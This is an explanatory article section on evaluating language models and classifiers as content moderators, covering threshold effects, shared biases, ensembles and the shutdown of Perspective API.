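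A high threshold could also explain part of GPT-4o's result. The published figures imply that each of the five models wrongly flagged at most about four of the 134 harmless slang sentences. GPT-4o flagged essentially none, so with a lower threshold it might have caught more of the toxic sentences without wrongly flagging many more harmless ones. The test may also have favoured Qwen3-Max, which helped select the terms and write the example sentences, but Gemini still did better.

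*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared how Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labeled content when prompted with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The models usually gave the same label, and when they did, they cited similar rules. Making the instructions more or less detailed left 95% to 96% of each model's labels unchanged. When the models disagreed, it was not always clear which was right. In one case, one human evaluator accepted both models' answers while another preferred Gemma's.

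### Why these comparisons can't isolate training text

It is unclear whether such differences come from the models' training text. Fasching and Lelkes noticed that both Mistral systems gave high scores and suggested that Mistral's architecture might be the cause, but two products from one company may also share training text, labelled examples and a policy on harmful content. Products from the same company can still differ, as when OpenAI's endpoint scored the sentences about Christians at 0.814 and GPT-4o scored them at 0.588.

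In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited systems that differ in many ways at once: four general models, four moderation systems and Perspective API. They tested each system on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities.

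However, the systems did not all perform the same task. The general models classified slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, but most of the moderation systems could not, so the researchers had to convert their outputs. Llama Guard 3 reports whether a text is unsafe under any of 14 categories, so a post flagged for sexual content would count as a derogatory use. WildGuard is designed to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly mentions racial slurs. Its scores counted as derogatory at 0.5 or above, while the cut-off for Perspective was 0.7.

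Some pairs in this audit share a pretraining corpus. ShieldGemma, for example, is Gemma 2 with further training for moderation, so any difference between the two must come from that training, the policy or the form of the output. Such pairs are useful for studying what happens after pretraining, but only controlled experiments, such as those with RoBERTa and Olmo-1B, can show the effect of the pretraining text.

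### Combining several models

Fasching and Lelkes recommend ensembles, which combine several models' answers by averaging or voting, to reduce the variation in how systems treat different groups. An ensemble gives steadier answers than the individual models in it, but Fasching and Lelkes had no human ratings, so they couldn't test whether its answers were closer to people's.

Combining models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right about 80% of texts. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 89.6%. If they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 80%. In the social norms data of Strimling and colleagues, the correlation between two models' errors was typically about 0.45. If the errors of four equally accurate models are related to that extent, the variance of their average error is

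0.45 + 0.55 / 4 = 0.59

times that of a single model. The typical error therefore falls by about 23%. With an unlimited number of such models it would fall by only 33%, and any bias that they all share would remain in full.

Language models often share the known biases. All seven that Yue tested too often flagged harmless comments that used "you" many times, even when they flagged as many comments overall as the crowd did, so an ensemble of them would do the same. Voting doesn't fix a shared low threshold either. If Haiku, Sonnet and Qwen ranked all comments alike, their majority vote would flag the same comments as Sonnet, 27% of the total, which is still more than three times the crowd's rate.

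Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models' and experts' choices of the better of two replies to a hateful post. In one set of comparisons, the model OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with other models but only 0.11 with the experts. Disagreement among the experts would also lower the second figure, but the gap is large enough that shared habits among the models probably explain part of it. They may also help explain a result in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*. OpenAI's moderation model came second to another detector, TweetHate, on texts that people had labelled, but first on a newer set that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had labelled. The texts differed too, so the labels may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

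This also makes it risky to choose models for an ensemble by how well they agree with one another, an option that Vishnubhotla and colleagues raise. That rule would have excluded Haiku from judging the safety of advice, although Haiku seemed to follow the written definition most closely. A better method is to label a sample by hand, recalibrate each model on it, and keep the models whose remaining errors are small and unrelated to one another. Combining RoBERTa versions with different political pretraining raised accuracy by one to two points, but those models had all learned from human labels first.

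### The closure of Perspective API

As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running, but it will shut down after December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

Much research depends on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 to help evaluate language models, and 29 to filter the models' pretraining data. From January, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements or apply the same tool to new texts. For example, Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective ranked hateful tweets best in eight languages, but it will be impossible to check whether this holds for newer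 tweets.

Repeating a measurement was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving researchers a way to keep using the old version. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that rescored a well-known collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Because nearly all the changes went in one direction, a shift in threshold is the most likely explanation, though the published labels alone can't prove it. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a benchmark of output toxicity.

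Studies that track toxicity over several years must now change tools partway through. If the new tool flags three times as many comments, toxicity will seem to triple at the switch. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new model on some of these texts, match its flag rate to Perspective's, and look for kinds of text on which the two still disagree. This helps connect the old results with the new ones, but researchers still need a sample of human labels to tell which tool is closer to human judgement.

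No existing replacement solves all these problems. Detoxify is free to download and stays the same unless its users modify it, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free, but researchers who call it by the name "omni-moderation-latest" may get a different model from one month to the next. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using downloadable models with clearly numbered versions, and publishing the full prompt whenever a language model does the labelling.
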